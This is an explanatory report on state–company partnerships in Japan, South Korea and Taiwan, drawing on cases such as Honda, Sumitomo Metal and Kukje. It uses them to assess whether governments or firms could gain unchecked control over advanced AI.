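# State–company partnerships in South Korea, Taiwan and Japan and the control of AGI

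## What a developmental state is and how to tell whether state and company are separate

South Korea, Taiwan and Japan are democracies whose governments have long financed, steered and part-owned some of their largest companies. Ministries in Tokyo and Seoul chose which industries should grow and arranged credit for them, and the government in Taipei helped found the chipmaker TSMC and still owns shares in it. Political scientists call such a government a developmental state, meaning that its bureaucracy makes industrial growth its main aim and steers private firms toward it.

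In 2025 and 2026 the three governments are taking a similar approach to advanced chips and artificial intelligence (AI). *From strategic upgrading to sovereign AI* (Buzna, 2026) lists a $65 billion Japanese package for data centres, supercomputers and chip production, $22.6 billion of Korean investment, loans and tax breaks, and $3 billion over three years in Taiwan. Buzna finds features of the old model in all three strategies, especially close coordination between ministries and industry. The stated aim is "sovereign AI", meaning models and computing that a country can build or run without foreign permission.

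Such close ties could give a government or a company the kind of unchecked control over powerful AI that people fear in autocracies, but state and company may still be separate. Separate here means that they can refuse and correct each other, and that courts, legislators, the press and voters can review both. Most of the evidence on the three countries concerns steel, chips, pensions and elections, so any conclusion about AI is an inference from other areas.

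### Developmental states, regulatory states and command economies

Chalmers Johnson, an American political scientist, named the developmental state and wrote the classic description of it. His *MITI and the Japanese Miracle* (1982) traces fifty years of Japanese industrial policy through the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI). Johnson starts from the fact that every state intervenes in its economy, if only for defence, factory safety or consumer protection, and distinguishes states by the purpose of their intervention.

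A regulatory state writes and enforces the rules of competition. Johnson's example was the United States, where antitrust lawyers care how large a firm may grow but no official decides which industries the country should have. In a developmental state, officials choose the industries, set a goal such as producing more steel, and use credit, tariffs and licences to get companies to help meet it.

A Soviet-type command economy, which people often confuse with the Japanese model, also has official goals, but in the Soviet Union the state owned the factories. Johnson argued that ownership and planning had become values in themselves there, regardless of any evidence of waste. Japanese officials treated planning as a tool for growth and did not object to large companies staying private and keeping their profits. This difference matters for separation because officials in a developmental state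 have to use inducement and pressure to get results from companies the state does not own, so the companies keep some ability to refuse.

Johnson warned that the state did not always predominate in Japan and that MITI was not the only agency that mattered. But he also described career bureaucrats who drafted nearly all legislation, controlled the budget and resisted political appointments below the rank of minister. Ministers tended to fear their own staff. He quoted a legal scholar who judged that Japanese bureaucrats had until recently been largely free from independent judicial review. A developmental state in this original sense leaves firms private but gives outsiders little say over the officials who steer them.

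### Embedded autonomy

In *Embedded Autonomy* (1995), the sociologist Peter Evans examined why state steering produces industries in some countries and theft in others, comparing how Brazil, India and South Korea tried to build computer industries in the 1970s and 1980s. He described two opposite types of state. In a predatory state, for which his example was Zaire, officials pursue their own gain and only personal ties hold the government together. A developmental state combines two features.

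Evans used the term "embedded autonomy" for officials who are close to business but not under its control. Their autonomy comes from a civil service that recruits on merit and rewards long careers, so they identify with the organisation and can resist people seeking favours. They are embedded because they have regular, institutional channels to industrialists, through which the two sides keep renegotiating goals and policies. Evans argued that officials need both, because without ties they would lack information about industry and could not rely on private firms to carry out a plan, and without autonomy they could not rise above the interests of the businessmen they deal with.

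He also sorted what such officials do into four roles, which are still useful for understanding the AI programmes of 2026. A state acts as custodian when it mainly polices firms, and as "demiurge" when it sets up its own enterprises to make ordinary goods. It acts as midwife when it uses tariffs or subsidies to draw private firms into a new industry. It practises husbandry when it coaxes and helps firms that already exist, for example by taking on risky research for them. Korea relied on midwifery and then husbandry, while Brazil and India put more effort into restrictive rules and state production. By the end of the 1980s Korea had the largest and sturdiest computer industry of the three.

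Two of Evans's findings bear directly on separation. First, embedded autonomy, as he originally formulated it, meant dense state links with industrial capital in particular, and he called this exclusionary from the point of view of other groups such as labour. Second, the policy's success reduced the state's leverage, because local firms that had grown strong enough to attract foreign partners such as IBM depended more on those partners' technology than on official protection. Evans found growth followed by political conflict, whereas the theory popular at the time predicted that officials and favoured firms would settle into a stagnant but stable exchange of favours.

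This evidence comes from one industry in three countries, of which this report covers only Korea, and the measure of success is industrial growth. Korea was under authoritarian rule for most of the period. A high score for embedded autonomy therefore shows that officials could resist business, but the concept was never meant to measure whether citizens could resist officials.

When Evans writes that "the state wants" something, he means that some group inside the state apparatus has a project, which other officials may oppose. With AI too, officials in a ministry of industry, a finance ministry and a president's office can want different things from the same company.

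### The three democracies and who reviews their governments

Japan is the oldest of the three democracies. Under its 1947 constitution, the parliament, called the Diet, chooses the prime minister, and the lower house can bring down a cabinet by a vote of no confidence. Elections are free, but the Liberal Democratic Party was in government for all but about four of the seventy years after its founding in 1955. The Supreme Court can strike down statutes but rarely does. Much of the practical check on a cabinet therefore comes from rivals within the ruling party, the press and the fear of losing seats.

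South Korea became a competitive democracy in 1987, when mass protests forced a military-backed government to accept direct presidential elections. That year's constitution gave the president a single five-year term and wide powers. The National Assembly can impeach a president by a two-thirds vote, and the Constitutional Court then decides whether to remove the president from office. The court removed Park Geun-hye in 2017 and Yoon Suk Yeol in 2025, so this check works in practice.

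Taiwan ended nearly four decades of martial law in 1987, elected its whole legislature in 1992 and held its first direct presidential election in 1996. Freedom House (2026), an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, says Taiwan has had regular peaceful transfers of power since 2000. It scored Taiwan 93 out of 100 and Japan 96 for 2025 (Taipei Times, 2026).

Those scores don't reflect a serious dispute in Taipei over who may check whom. The president nominates the justices of the Constitutional Court and the members of the Control Yuan, a watchdog that investigates officials, and the legislature confirms them. Opposition parties control the legislature. Focus Taiwan's *KMT, TPP legislators reject all 27 of Lai's Control Yuan nominees* (2026) reports that they voted down all of President Lai Ching-te's choices for the watchdog on September 29, 2026. The executive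 has responded by blocking laws that the legislature passed. Premier Cho Jung-tai has withheld the countersignature that a bill needs before it takes effect. Focus Taiwan's *Premier defends use of countersignature as U.S. scholar raises concerns* (2026) quotes an American scholar who called the tactic "blatantly unconstitutional".

A constitutional court would normally settle such a dispute, but Taiwan's could not issue substantive rulings for most of 2025. International IDEA, an intergovernmental body that rates democracies, cut Taiwan's judicial independence score from 0.739 in 2024 to 0.673 in 2025, moving it from the high band to the middle one, according to the Chinese-language news report *台灣「司法獨立」全球排名下滑!法務部:憲法法庭停擺是重要原因* (張, 2026). In that report, the Justice Ministry blames the court's long shutdown and points out that Taiwan still ranks 19th in the world for the rule of law overall,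 while a legal scholar blames the government for being slow to nominate justices. The ruling party blames the opposition, saying it raised the number of justices required for a decision and rejected the nominees, according to *國際報告稱台灣司法開倒車 黃子一列4原因* from the broadcaster 三立新聞網.

This deadlock has mixed effects on the control of AI. Buzna notes that political disputes and late budgets have slowed Taiwan's AI projects, and a government that cannot pass its budget on time will struggle to seize control of AI. But the deadlock also leaves nobody to rule on whether a minister's order to a company was lawful.

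### What AGI is and why control of it matters

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Researchers use several rival definitions. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) ask whether a system can match or exceed the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They tested AI on ten equally weighted cognitive abilities, such as reasoning and long-term memory, and scored GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of 2025, at 57%. They say that this score does not predict how much work AI will automate. A definition based on work fits questions of power better, because rulers and companies depend on other people's work.

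Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has described AGI as a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task that humans can. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that this leaves out physical tasks. The omission matters here because an AI that drafts orders and reads intercepted messages does not replace the police officer who comes to the door.

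Whether AGI already exists is in dispute. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip designer Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same about the model. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a threshold, and that no generally accepted test exists. Astra's results are uneven, with 97.6% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI came with the first large language models, while Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term, finds that Astra only does faster what he could do himself. The analysis below assumes only that the share of work AI can do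 is large and rising.

Control of AGI matters because rulers now depend on other people's cooperation. Anyone who wants to rig a vote count, spy on opponents or run a ministry against the law needs thousands of clerks, engineers, lawyers and analysts, and some of them refuse, resign or talk to a reporter. AI systems that do the same work and obey a handful of people would remove much of that obstacle. A government that controls a steelmaker gets steel, but a government or company that controls AGI would get something closer to a loyal workforce. This is an inference about systems that do not yet work on such a scale, and people disagree about how far to trust it.

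### Command, capture and collusion

Close ties between a state and an AI company could go wrong in three ways. The state may command the firm, with ministers deciding what the model does and who may use it, and managers who object losing their jobs or their funding. The firm may capture the state by gaining control of the public bodies meant to steer or regulate it. Or the two may collude against everyone else, trading protection for loyalty, with neither in charge.

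Making a company harder for the state to command can make it easier for the company to capture the state. A company with its own money, foreign customers and popular products can defy a minister, but it can also intimidate one. In Evans's account of Korea, the risk shifted from command towards capture as the firms that the state had nurtured grew strong enough to need it less. With a weak company, the main worry is that the state will command it, so a firm's strength alone is little guide to safety.

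Collusion is harder to detect because each partner may be able to refuse the other but have no reason to. Embedded autonomy favours collusion because officials and industrialists meet regularly and exclude everyone else. In Evans's cases, the officials' professional pride and the firms' need to sell abroad kept the arrangement in check, but neither protects voters whom both partners would like to ignore.

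### Five questions for every period

This report uses the following five questions to compare a steel ministry of the 1960s with an AI venture of 2026. They are a working tool and do not come from Johnson or Evans.

1. Can the state choose or remove the firm's leaders?
2. Can it cut off money, licences or chips?
3. Can the firm refuse and survive?
4. Can the firm buy policy?
5. Can a court, legislature, press or electorate undo the arrangement?

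If the state can replace the firm's leaders and cut off its supplies, and the firm could not survive refusing the state, the danger is that the state commands the firm. If the firm can refuse and can also buy policy, the danger is that it captures the state. Only the fifth question can help detect collusion, because it is the only one about people outside the partnership.

Some of the answers are in statutes and share registers, but many are not. A Japanese ministry could often steer a company through administrative guidance, which was informal instruction without a legal order. Companies knew that the same office handed out licences and credit. Chips also give a government leverage, because training a frontier model (one of the most capable in existence at a given time) takes thousands of specialised processors, and a government that buys them in bulk decides who gets them. A company that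 refuses a government's request is more likely to survive if it has other lenders, other customers or another country to work in. A foreign partner can provide all of these, but the company then depends on that partner.

Buying policy includes bribes, campaign money, well-paid posts for retired officials and implicit threats to close a plant before an election. A legal power to undo the arrangement is weak evidence that it can be undone until somebody has used that power, and the Taiwanese court shows that a review body can exist in law and be unable to rule. Most answers about whether state and company are separate will therefore be partial, and they can change within a year.

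### How to read an ownership stake

Whether a state can choose a company's leaders depends partly on how many shares it holds and on the voting rules. Shareholders elect directors and decide other routine matters by ordinary resolution, which requires a majority of the votes. Mergers, the sale of the whole business and changes to the articles of association (the company's constitution) require a special resolution, which normally needs two thirds of the votes.

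These fractions usually apply to the votes at the meeting, not to all shares. Suppose that holders of 60% of the shares vote. Someone with a little over 30% of the shares then has a majority, and someone with a little over 20% has more than a third of the votes and can block a merger. A large public pension fund can therefore have influence far out of proportion to its shareholding, particularly when the other shares are spread among small investors. Korean law limits this effect by also requiring the votes in favour to equal at least a quarter of all voting shares for an ordinary resolution and a third for a special one.

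| Share of the votes at the meeting | What the holder can do |
|---|---|
| More than one half | Pass ordinary resolutions and, without cumulative voting, fill every board seat |
| At least two thirds | Pass special resolutions without anyone's help |
| More than one third | Block special resolutions |
| More than 1/(*n* + 1), under cumulative voting for *n* seats | Be sure of one board seat |
| A single golden share | Veto the decisions on its list |

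In Japan and Korea, a shareholder with more than a third of the votes can block a special resolution. In Taiwan, a simple majority of the votes is enough to pass one if holders of two thirds of all shares attend. If fewer attend, a listed company can still pass it with two thirds of the votes, as long as more than half of all shares are present. A shareholder with 35% of a Taiwanese company therefore cannot count on a veto.

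Cumulative voting protects minority shareholders in board elections. Each share carries as many votes as there are seats to fill, and its owner may give them all to one candidate. Suppose a company has 100 shares and five board seats, and one holder has 70 shares and another has 30. If each seat is filled by a separate majority vote, the larger holder wins all five. Under cumulative voting, the smaller holder can give all 150 of its votes to one candidate. The larger holder has 350 votes, too few to give five candidates more than 150 each, so it loses one seat. To be sure of *k* seats out of *n*, a holder needs more than *k*/(*n* + 1) of the votes, which here means more than one sixth for one seat and more than one third for two. Taiwan requires cumulative voting. Most Japanese companies exclude it in their articles of incorporation. Korean companies could also exclude it until September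 2026, when a change in the law ended that option for the largest listed ones.

In Japan, shareholders can generally remove a director mid-term by ordinary resolution, but in Korea and Taiwan they need a special resolution. The Korean or Taiwanese government may therefore have enough votes to help appoint a chief executive but too few to remove them before their term ends.

A golden share is a special share that lets its holder veto decisions listed in the company's articles of association, whatever percentage of the company it owns. The British government kept one when it privatised the engine maker Rolls-Royce in 1987, chiefly to keep the company out of foreign hands. The holder's power depends on which decisions are listed. A ministry with a golden share and no other stock might be able to stop an AI company from selling itself to a foreign buyer, but it would have no say over the next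 chief executive unless the articles gave it one.

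## How governments steered companies before 1987

Of the three countries, only Japan held free elections throughout its years of fastest growth. Two generals who had seized power, Park Chung-hee (1961 to 1979) and Chun Doo-hwan (1980 to 1988), ruled South Korea. The Kuomintang, the Nationalist party that lost the Chinese civil war in 1949, governed Taiwan under martial law. All three governments steered companies with credit, permits and informal pressure. They differed in what happened to companies that refused, and the best evidence of this comes from a few well-documented disputes.

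### What Japan's industry ministry could give and withhold

Japan was short of dollars in the 1950s, and companies had to get foreign currency from the government to import coal, cotton or machinery. Officials drew up a foreign-exchange budget, and MITI, the industry ministry, divided it among importers. Johnson called these allocations the ministry's decisive tool. In his view, whoever controlled the budget controlled the entire economy until 1964, when Japan liberalised its trade and the budget ended.

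MITI also decided which foreign technology could enter Japan. Under the Foreign Capital Law of 1950, a Japanese firm needed the ministry's approval to buy a foreign patent or form a joint venture. Officials used this power to push down the foreign seller's royalties, or to delay a technology until they thought the industry was ready for it. The company that later became Sony waited months, from 1953 into 1954, for MITI to release $25,000 for a transistor licence.

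Officials also influenced companies less directly, through credit. Before the war, about 66% of Japanese companies' capital was their own. By 1972 about 16% was, and most of the rest came from banks. Those banks depended on the Bank of Japan, which Johnson regarded as an arm of the Ministry of Finance. MITI had little money of its own to hand out, but many observers believed that lenders were more willing to fund projects it supported.

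In recessions MITI helped to run cartels, which are agreements among competitors to limit output or fix prices. Japanese law allowed formal "depression cartels", but these didn't bind their members, and companies often preferred an informal agreement backed by MITI. The ministry also used this kind of informal administrative guidance for much of its day-to-day steering.

Japanese officials also had to think about their next jobs, because they usually retired between the ages of 50 and 55 and then moved into senior posts in companies, banks, public corporations or politics. This move is called *amakudari*, or "descent from heaven". By custom, when one official became vice-minister, the top career post in a ministry, those who had joined in the same year resigned, so men in their early fifties were regularly looking for work. The law made them wait two years before joining a company they had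 dealt with, unless the government's personnel authority gave permission. Tomisaburo Hirai, MITI's vice-minister in the mid-1950s, went to the steelmaker Yawata and later became president of its successor, Nippon Steel.

Amakudari, the custom of retired officials taking jobs in companies, could help either the ministry or the company. A retired official inside a company gave the ministry a contact who understood its wishes. But an official who hoped to work for a steelmaker after retiring had a reason not to offend steelmakers while in office. The custom is therefore evidence that ministries and companies were close, but it is very weak evidence of which side was in charge.

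In *Capitalist Politicians, Socialist Bureaucrats?*, Miwa and Ramseyer (2002) examine what MITI could do to a company that ignored it, and argue that the ministry's power is largely a legend. By their figures, the share of imports that needed no permit rose from 44% in 1960 to 92% in 1963. The state-owned Japan Development Bank made subsidised loans, but more than a third of its lending in the 1960s went to ocean shipping. Sanko Steamship had refused government loans since the 1950s because of the conditions attached, and it grew faster than any other shipping company it competed with. Even in cotton spinning, which MITI was supposed to control by allocating raw cotton, hundreds of tiny firms with unregistered machines produced nearly 15% of the output by 1961.

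This evidence is strong on imports in the 1960s but less strong on technology licences, which Miwa and Ramseyer hardly discuss and which MITI still controlled after it had lost most of its power over trade. Johnson conceded that he could not prove that any particular industry would have failed to grow without the ministry. For the question of separation, though, whether a company could defy MITI matters more than whether MITI caused Japan's growth.

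### Honda and the Specified Industries bill

MITI's officials knew that freer trade would weaken them, and they feared that foreign companies would crush Japan's many small producers. In the early 1960s they tried to replace their old powers with a new law. Honda's *The Road to Producing Automobiles* describes the plan for the car industry that the ministry announced in May 1961. It sorted carmakers into three groups, with two companies making ordinary passenger cars, two or three making luxury and sports models, and another two or three making very small cars. Existing companies would merge, and new ones would find it hard to enter. The plan grew into the more general Specified Industries bill, which covered other industries that MITI thought too weak to face foreign competition.

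Honda made motorcycles and had no car on the market. Its founder, Soichiro Honda, complained to Shigeru Sahashi, the MITI official most closely associated with the bill. By Honda's own account, he told the ministry that it had no right to stop him and said, "If MITI wanted us to merge, then they should buy our shares". The ministry held no Honda shares, so it could not vote at a shareholders' meeting or replace him.

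Soichiro Honda also hurried to enter the industry before the bill could become law and shut him out. In January 1962 the company told its engineers to finish prototypes of small sports cars and small trucks in four and a half months. He drove one of the sports cars round the new Suzuka circuit on June 5. The truck went on sale in August 1963 and a larger sports car in October. The company had dropped the smaller sports car partly because of the bill, since a tiny truck and a 500 cc car would put it in two of MITI's three groups. The threat of exclusion therefore brought Honda into the industry sooner, before its factories were ready.

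MITI sent the bill to the Diet in March 1963. The session ended in July without a vote. The government tried again in January 1964, but the bill lapsed. Banks and business leaders disliked a measure that reminded them of wartime controls, and few politicians in the governing Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) wanted to fight for it. Contemporaries called it the bill without a sponsor. Naohiro Amaya, a senior MITI official, later concluded that its fatal flaw was that it stated openly what the ministry had long been doing quietly.

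Honda's account comes from the company itself and makes a hero of its founder. No law ever ordered Honda to stay out of carmaking, so the company never had to survive an open conflict with the state. The dates and the fate of the bill are not in doubt, however. The Diet, Japan's parliament, mattered even though, according to Johnson, it amended the government's budget only once between 1955 and the 1970s. Officials needed the Diet to give them a new legal power over companies, but it did not act on the bill.

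Newspapers helped Honda too. Soichiro Honda wanted a red sports car, but regulations reserved red paint for emergency vehicles. After failing to persuade the Ministry of Transport, he complained in the *Asahi Shimbun*, a national daily, that no other industrial country let the state monopolise a colour. The ministry eventually approved the paint, and other companies soon used it.

### Sumitomo Metal and the coking coal

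The best-known test of MITI's power came in 1965, after Sahashi had become vice-minister. Demand for steel had fallen, and the six largest producers wanted to raise prices by producing less. On July 12 their presidents agreed to hold output for the next three months to 90% of its level between October 1964 and March 1965. They brought MITI in because they hoped its endorsement would protect them from prosecution for price-fixing and stop any of them from breaking the agreement.

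Sumitomo Metal was unhappy with the quotas. It had invested heavily in new plant and exported more than its rivals, and it wanted the quotas to cover only domestic sales. Its president was Hosai Hyuga, whom Hamada (2014), in *The Development of Japan Steel Industry in Post-War and Entrepreneurship*, counts among the executives who made the post-war steel industry competitive. Sumitomo went along with the cuts for a few months, but in November, when the other members had still not given way, it announced that it would stop complying.

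MITI ordered the company to comply. On November 19 Sahashi said the ministry would limit Sumitomo's imports of coking coal, the fuel blast furnaces use to turn ore into iron. Coal was one of the few raw materials that still needed an import permit, because the LDP relied on votes from Japanese mining villages. Sumitomo said it would go to court if MITI carried out the threat.

Miwa and Ramseyer used newspapers of the time to work out how much harm MITI's threat to limit Sumitomo's coal could do. Sumitomo had about two months' supply in reserve and planned to make about 10% more steel than its quota. If MITI gave it only enough coal for the quota, the company would use a tenth of a month's supply from the reserve each month, so the reserve would last about twenty months. To empty it in six, the ministry would have had to cut the company's coal by a third. Even then, Sumitomo could have bought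 pig iron abroad without a permit.

MITI gave Sumitomo all the coal it needed for its quota, and in early December it said that it might leave exports out of the limits on steel production. The two sides settled in mid-January 1966. Sumitomo had exceeded its quota for the last quarter of 1965 by 88,000 tons, 55,000 of which it had exported. The industry took only the other 33,000 tons off the company's next quota. That summer Sumitomo announced that it would ignore any limits that ran into October, and MITI ended them at the end of August.

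Most scholars described this episode as a victory for the ministry. The legal scholar Frank Upham, in *Law and Social Change in Postwar Japan* (1987), wrote that Hyuga visited the heads of the other steelmakers in December to promise his cooperation, and called the concession he received a minor one. Johnson also thought MITI had won. But Upham's facts and those of Miwa and Ramseyer fit together fairly well. Hyuga made a public show of cooperating, and the company got the export exemption it had asked for. This looks like a bargain that gave the company most of what it wanted while letting the ministry save face.

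MITI was also probably not pursuing a policy of its own. Sumitomo's five rivals had set the quotas and then asked the ministry to enforce them. From Sumitomo's side, the episode was closer to regulatory capture than to a state commanding a company, since its competitors were using the ministry's authority. Sumitomo also seems to have learned that contacts at the ministry were useful. It later hired Yoshifumi Kumagai, a former MITI vice-minister, and made him its president in 1978.

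Hyuga's threat to sue was risky in 1965, because nobody knew how a court would treat a ministry that used one power to enforce an unrelated wish. The Tokyo District Court answered that question in 1969, when it ruled that MITI had acted illegally in refusing to let a trade group ship equipment to exhibitions in Beijing and Shanghai. MITI had refused because the shipment would have broken an understanding with the United States and its allies on exports to communist countries. The judges held that the foreign-exchange statute allowed MITI to consider direct economic effects, which did not include fear of American retaliation.

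Later rulings went further. In the early 1970s oil refiners cut output and fixed prices under MITI's supervision, and in 1980 courts convicted them of a crime even though they had followed official guidance. The Supreme Court upheld most of the convictions in 1984. The mayor of Musashino, a Tokyo suburb, was convicted of a crime for refusing water to a developer who wouldn't donate to local schools. These cases gave companies a good legal reason to refuse improper requests. But the earliest of these rulings dates from 1969, late in the years of fastest growth. Miwa and Ramseyer treat the rulings as proof that officials had always been weak, but they are applying later law to the 1950s and early 1960s.

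### Credit and punishment in Korea

Park Chung-hee took power in a coup in May 1961. Within weeks his junta arrested leading businessmen for "illicit wealth", which in many cases meant profits from favours under the previous government. Samsung's founder, Lee Byung-chul, was in Tokyo and came home to negotiate. The junta released the businessmen after they promised to invest in industries the government wanted, and it took over their shares in the commercial banks.

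For the next two decades the state ran the banks. It sold its shares in several of them in the early 1980s but still helped choose their presidents. Its control of the banks mattered more than it would have elsewhere because Korean companies had so little money of their own. Loans financed about 80% of their assets in the mid-1970s, according to *Political Institutions and Economic Performance* (Johnson 1987). The big Japanese groups had their own banks, but the chaebol, Korea's large family-controlled groups, had to borrow from government-controlled institutions. The government also had to approve any loan from abroad.

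Johnson quotes a Harvard-led study of what happened to Korean companies that disappointed officials. Tax inspectors might look closely at their accounts, and banks might ignore their loan applications or decline to renew existing loans. If that failed, the government gave orders. The study found that firms soon learned to comply.

Park used this power to increase exports. He chaired monthly meetings on export targets, and a company with a confirmed foreign order could borrow almost automatically. In the late 1960s banks charged around 6% on such loans, well below the rate of inflation, while an ordinary borrower paid more than 20%. Many governments subsidised industry, but the economist Alice Amsden argued in *Asia's Next Giant* (1989) that the Korean government demanded measurable performance in return and withdrew support from companies that failed to deliver it. She called this principle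 "reciprocity". Exports were a useful measure because a company could meet its target only by finding foreign customers, not by pleasing an official.

The reciprocity between the state and large companies excluded workers. The government outlawed strikes, and only about one industrial worker in ten belonged to a union. Ordinary savers also lost out in August 1972, when Park issued an emergency decree that froze companies' debts to private moneylenders and turned them into long-term loans at a much lower interest rate. Many of those lenders were households with modest savings, so the decree shifted wealth from them to indebted companies. An elected legislature would have found it hard to pass such a measure.

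A Korean company that borrowed abroad needed a government guarantee, and Johnson cites estimates that the ruling party charged 10% to 15% of the loan for it. Foreign commercial lenders supplied $256 million in 1966 and 1967, so a 10% charge would have yielded more than $25 million. Johnson argues that this income made Park independent of any single donor at home, which may be right. The charge also taught every large borrower that it had to pay for approval.

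Park's most ambitious use of credit was the heavy and chemical industry drive of 1973 to 1979. The government gave cheap loans and tax breaks to steel, other metals, shipbuilding, machinery, electronics and chemicals. The motive was partly military, because the United States had withdrawn a division from Korea in 1971 and Park wanted a domestic arms industry. The drive began a few months after he dissolved the National Assembly and imposed a constitution that abolished direct presidential elections.

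*Manufacturing Revolutions* (2025), by the economist Nathan Lane, compares the industries that the government targeted in Park's industrial drive with manufacturing industries that it left alone. Lane has data from before, during and after the drive, so a gap that opens after 1973 can reasonably count as an effect of the policy. The targeted industries grew much faster than the others and kept their advantage after Park's assassination in 1979 ended the drive. Companies that bought their products also benefited.

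These are probably the best estimates available, and they make it hard to argue that the drive was simply a waste. But comparing industries can't show whether the drive made Korea as a whole grow faster, because a loan to a shipyard might otherwise have gone to a textile mill. It also can't show whether the same subsidies would have worked under an elected government.

The drive also strengthened companies relative to the state. Amsden calculated that the combined sales of the ten largest chaebol rose from 15% of gross national product in 1974 to 67% in 1984. These figures overstate the groups' weight, because sales count the same goods several times as they pass between firms, but the groups clearly grew faster than the economy. Evans found the same shift in the computer industry, where the companies that the state had nurtured came to need it less.

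### The end of the Kukje group

Size did not yet protect a Korean company from the president. In 1980 Chun's new regime made Samsung give up its television network, TBC, to the state broadcaster. In 1985 it broke up an entire business group.

Yang Chung-mo started in the shoe business in Busan and built Kukje into South Korea's seventh-largest conglomerate, with interests in textiles, trade, securities and engineering. Chun's government expected large donations from business groups. According to Yang's obituary in The Korea Times (2009), the group's decline began when he ignored one of Chun's fundraising drives. In February 1985 Korea First Bank, Kukje's main lender, announced a plan to dissolve the group. Other conglomerates, including Hanil and Dongkuk, took over its companies.

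Kukje had heavy debts, so the government could say it was insolvent, but most Korean groups also had heavy debts and the state kept supporting many of them. Because nearly every company depended on official credit, the government could find a commercial reason to ruin almost any of them.

Yang had no court he could usefully turn to. In October 1985 the National Assembly rejected a motion by opposition legislators to impeach the chief justice, whom they accused of failing to protect judges' independence, according to K-Developedia, an online archive on Korea's development. Yang could bring a constitutional complaint only after the democratic constitution of 1987 created a court to hear it. In *Case on the Dissolution of Kukje Group* (1993), eight years after the group was dissolved, the Constitutional Court of Korea found that officials were behind the bank's announcement. It held that the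 state had in fact exercised power over the company and that doing so was unconstitutional.

### State enterprises and small firms in Taiwan

In Taiwan, the Kuomintang steered companies more by owning them than by punishing them. State companies ran electricity, oil refining, steel and shipbuilding, and the state owned the main banks. In 1976 public enterprises produced 22% of Taiwan's output, compared with 9% in Korea, and they received most bank loans. The party also owned companies itself, so it didn't have to ask businessmen for money.

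The rest of the economy consisted largely of small family firms that made shoes, toys, clothes and electrical parts for export. Many raised money from relatives or informal lenders. The party's leaders had come from the mainland and governed a Taiwanese majority, so they had political reasons not to help local businessmen build companies as big as Samsung.

Robert Wade's *Governing the Market* (1990) gives the fullest account of how Taiwan's government steered companies. Wade argued against economists who credited Taiwan's success to free markets. According to Wade, officials led in some industries by building a steelworks or a petrochemical plant that private investors would not risk, and in others they gave modest help to what companies were already doing. State control of basic materials also gave the government influence over the private firms that used them. Officials often steered companies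 gently, for example by delaying an application to import a component until the company had looked for a Taiwanese supplier.

Electronics is the clearest example of this method. In 1973 Taiwan's government founded the Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI) to acquire technology that no small firm could afford. ITRI licensed a chip-making process from the American company RCA in 1976, sent engineers there to learn it and built a pilot factory at home. It spun off United Microelectronics in 1980 and TSMC in 1987. The state took the early risk, and its engineers later left to run businesses.

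No case of a Taiwanese company defying the state became as famous as those of Honda and Sumitomo in Japan. Small exporters that borrowed from relatives and sold to American department stores could ignore much official advice. But they had no collective voice and could not change the government. The ruling party supervised the unions and influenced the choice of their leaders, martial law banned strikes, and most members of the legislature had won their seats on the mainland in the 1940s.

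### Did the model need authoritarian rule?

Johnson thought rapid growth and limited democracy were connected, and he described even Japan as "soft authoritarianism". He meant that it had a very strong bureaucracy with little supervision, and one party in power for more than three decades. In a study of all three countries, Xu writes that an "essentially undemocratic government" pushed private initiative.

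Johnson argued that industrial policy takes many years and has to favour some industries while refusing others. The losers will complain, and politicians who face an election will want to help them. Officials can therefore follow a long plan, he reasoned, only if a lasting monopoly of political power shields them from these demands. In Japan, Johnson said, politicians reigned while bureaucrats ruled. The politicians set broad goals, held off pressure groups and took the blame for scandals.

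Johnson argued that planners needed stability and that authoritarian rule was one way of getting it. He did not claim that repression causes growth, noting that authoritarian government is the most common kind in the world and only rarely brings rapid, widely shared growth. He thought Japan had managed with the least authoritarian rule. It was easy to say that Korea and Taiwan would have done better with less of it, he wrote, but he knew of no examples to support that view. With so few cases to compare, the lack of such examples proves little.

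Japan's experience suggests that planners can have enough stability to work without the power to arrest businessmen or rig elections, if one accepts that Japan was democratic enough. Opposition parties ran freely, newspapers attacked MITI, and the Diet let the Specified Industries bill die. When industrial pollution became a national scandal in the 1960s, voters and local activists forced a change of course that would not have been possible in Park's Korea, and a special session of the Diet passed 14 environmental laws in 1970.

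The example has serious limits, however. Voters could punish the LDP, but they did not remove it from government before 1987. The party took its money from big business and many of its votes from farmers, whose districts had more seats than their population justified. Johnson saw a balance in this, since a party that depends on two groups is harder for either to capture. In 1983, while most ministries faced budget cuts of 5% to 10%, the government still paid farmers more for their rice. Consumers and workers had no comparable place in the arrangement.

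Miwa and Ramseyer argue instead that Japanese voters elected politicians who believed in markets and never gave bureaucrats the power to plan. If they are right, Japan was an ordinary capitalist democracy, and its history can't show whether voters will tolerate a developmental state. If Johnson is right, Japan had such a state because its democracy was incomplete. Either way, Japan is a weaker example of voters tolerating such a state than it first seems. The disputes of the 1960s support a view between the two, in which the ministry had real influence but regularly failed when a determined company resisted or parliament was indifferent.

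In an essay on South Korea, Johnson described a strategy that had produced high economic but low political development. By the 1980s, people who had accepted hardship in the 1960s felt that power was unfairly distributed, and he saw the demand for democracy as a response to that imbalance.

### Sumitomo and Kukje side by side

Both companies displeased a powerful official and depended on something the state could withhold. But the answers to the five questions about state and company are very different for the two companies.

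| Question | Sumitomo Metal, 1965 | Kukje, 1985 |
|---|---|---|
| Can the state choose or remove the firm's leaders? | No. MITI had no votes, and Hyuga stayed on as president. | In effect, yes. Yang lost his companies. |
| Can it cut off money, licences or chips? | Partly. It controlled coking coal, but the company had reserves and could import pig iron. | Yes. The government controlled the banks. |
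| Can the firm refuse and survive? | Yes, and it won its main demand. | No. |
| Can the firm buy policy? | Sumitomo didn't, but its rivals had MITI enforce their cartel. | Donations bought protection, and Yang did not pay enough. |
| Can a court, legislature, press or electorate undo the arrangement? | Probably. The company threatened to sue, and a court ruled against MITI in a similar case in 1969. | Only in 1993, too late to save the group. |

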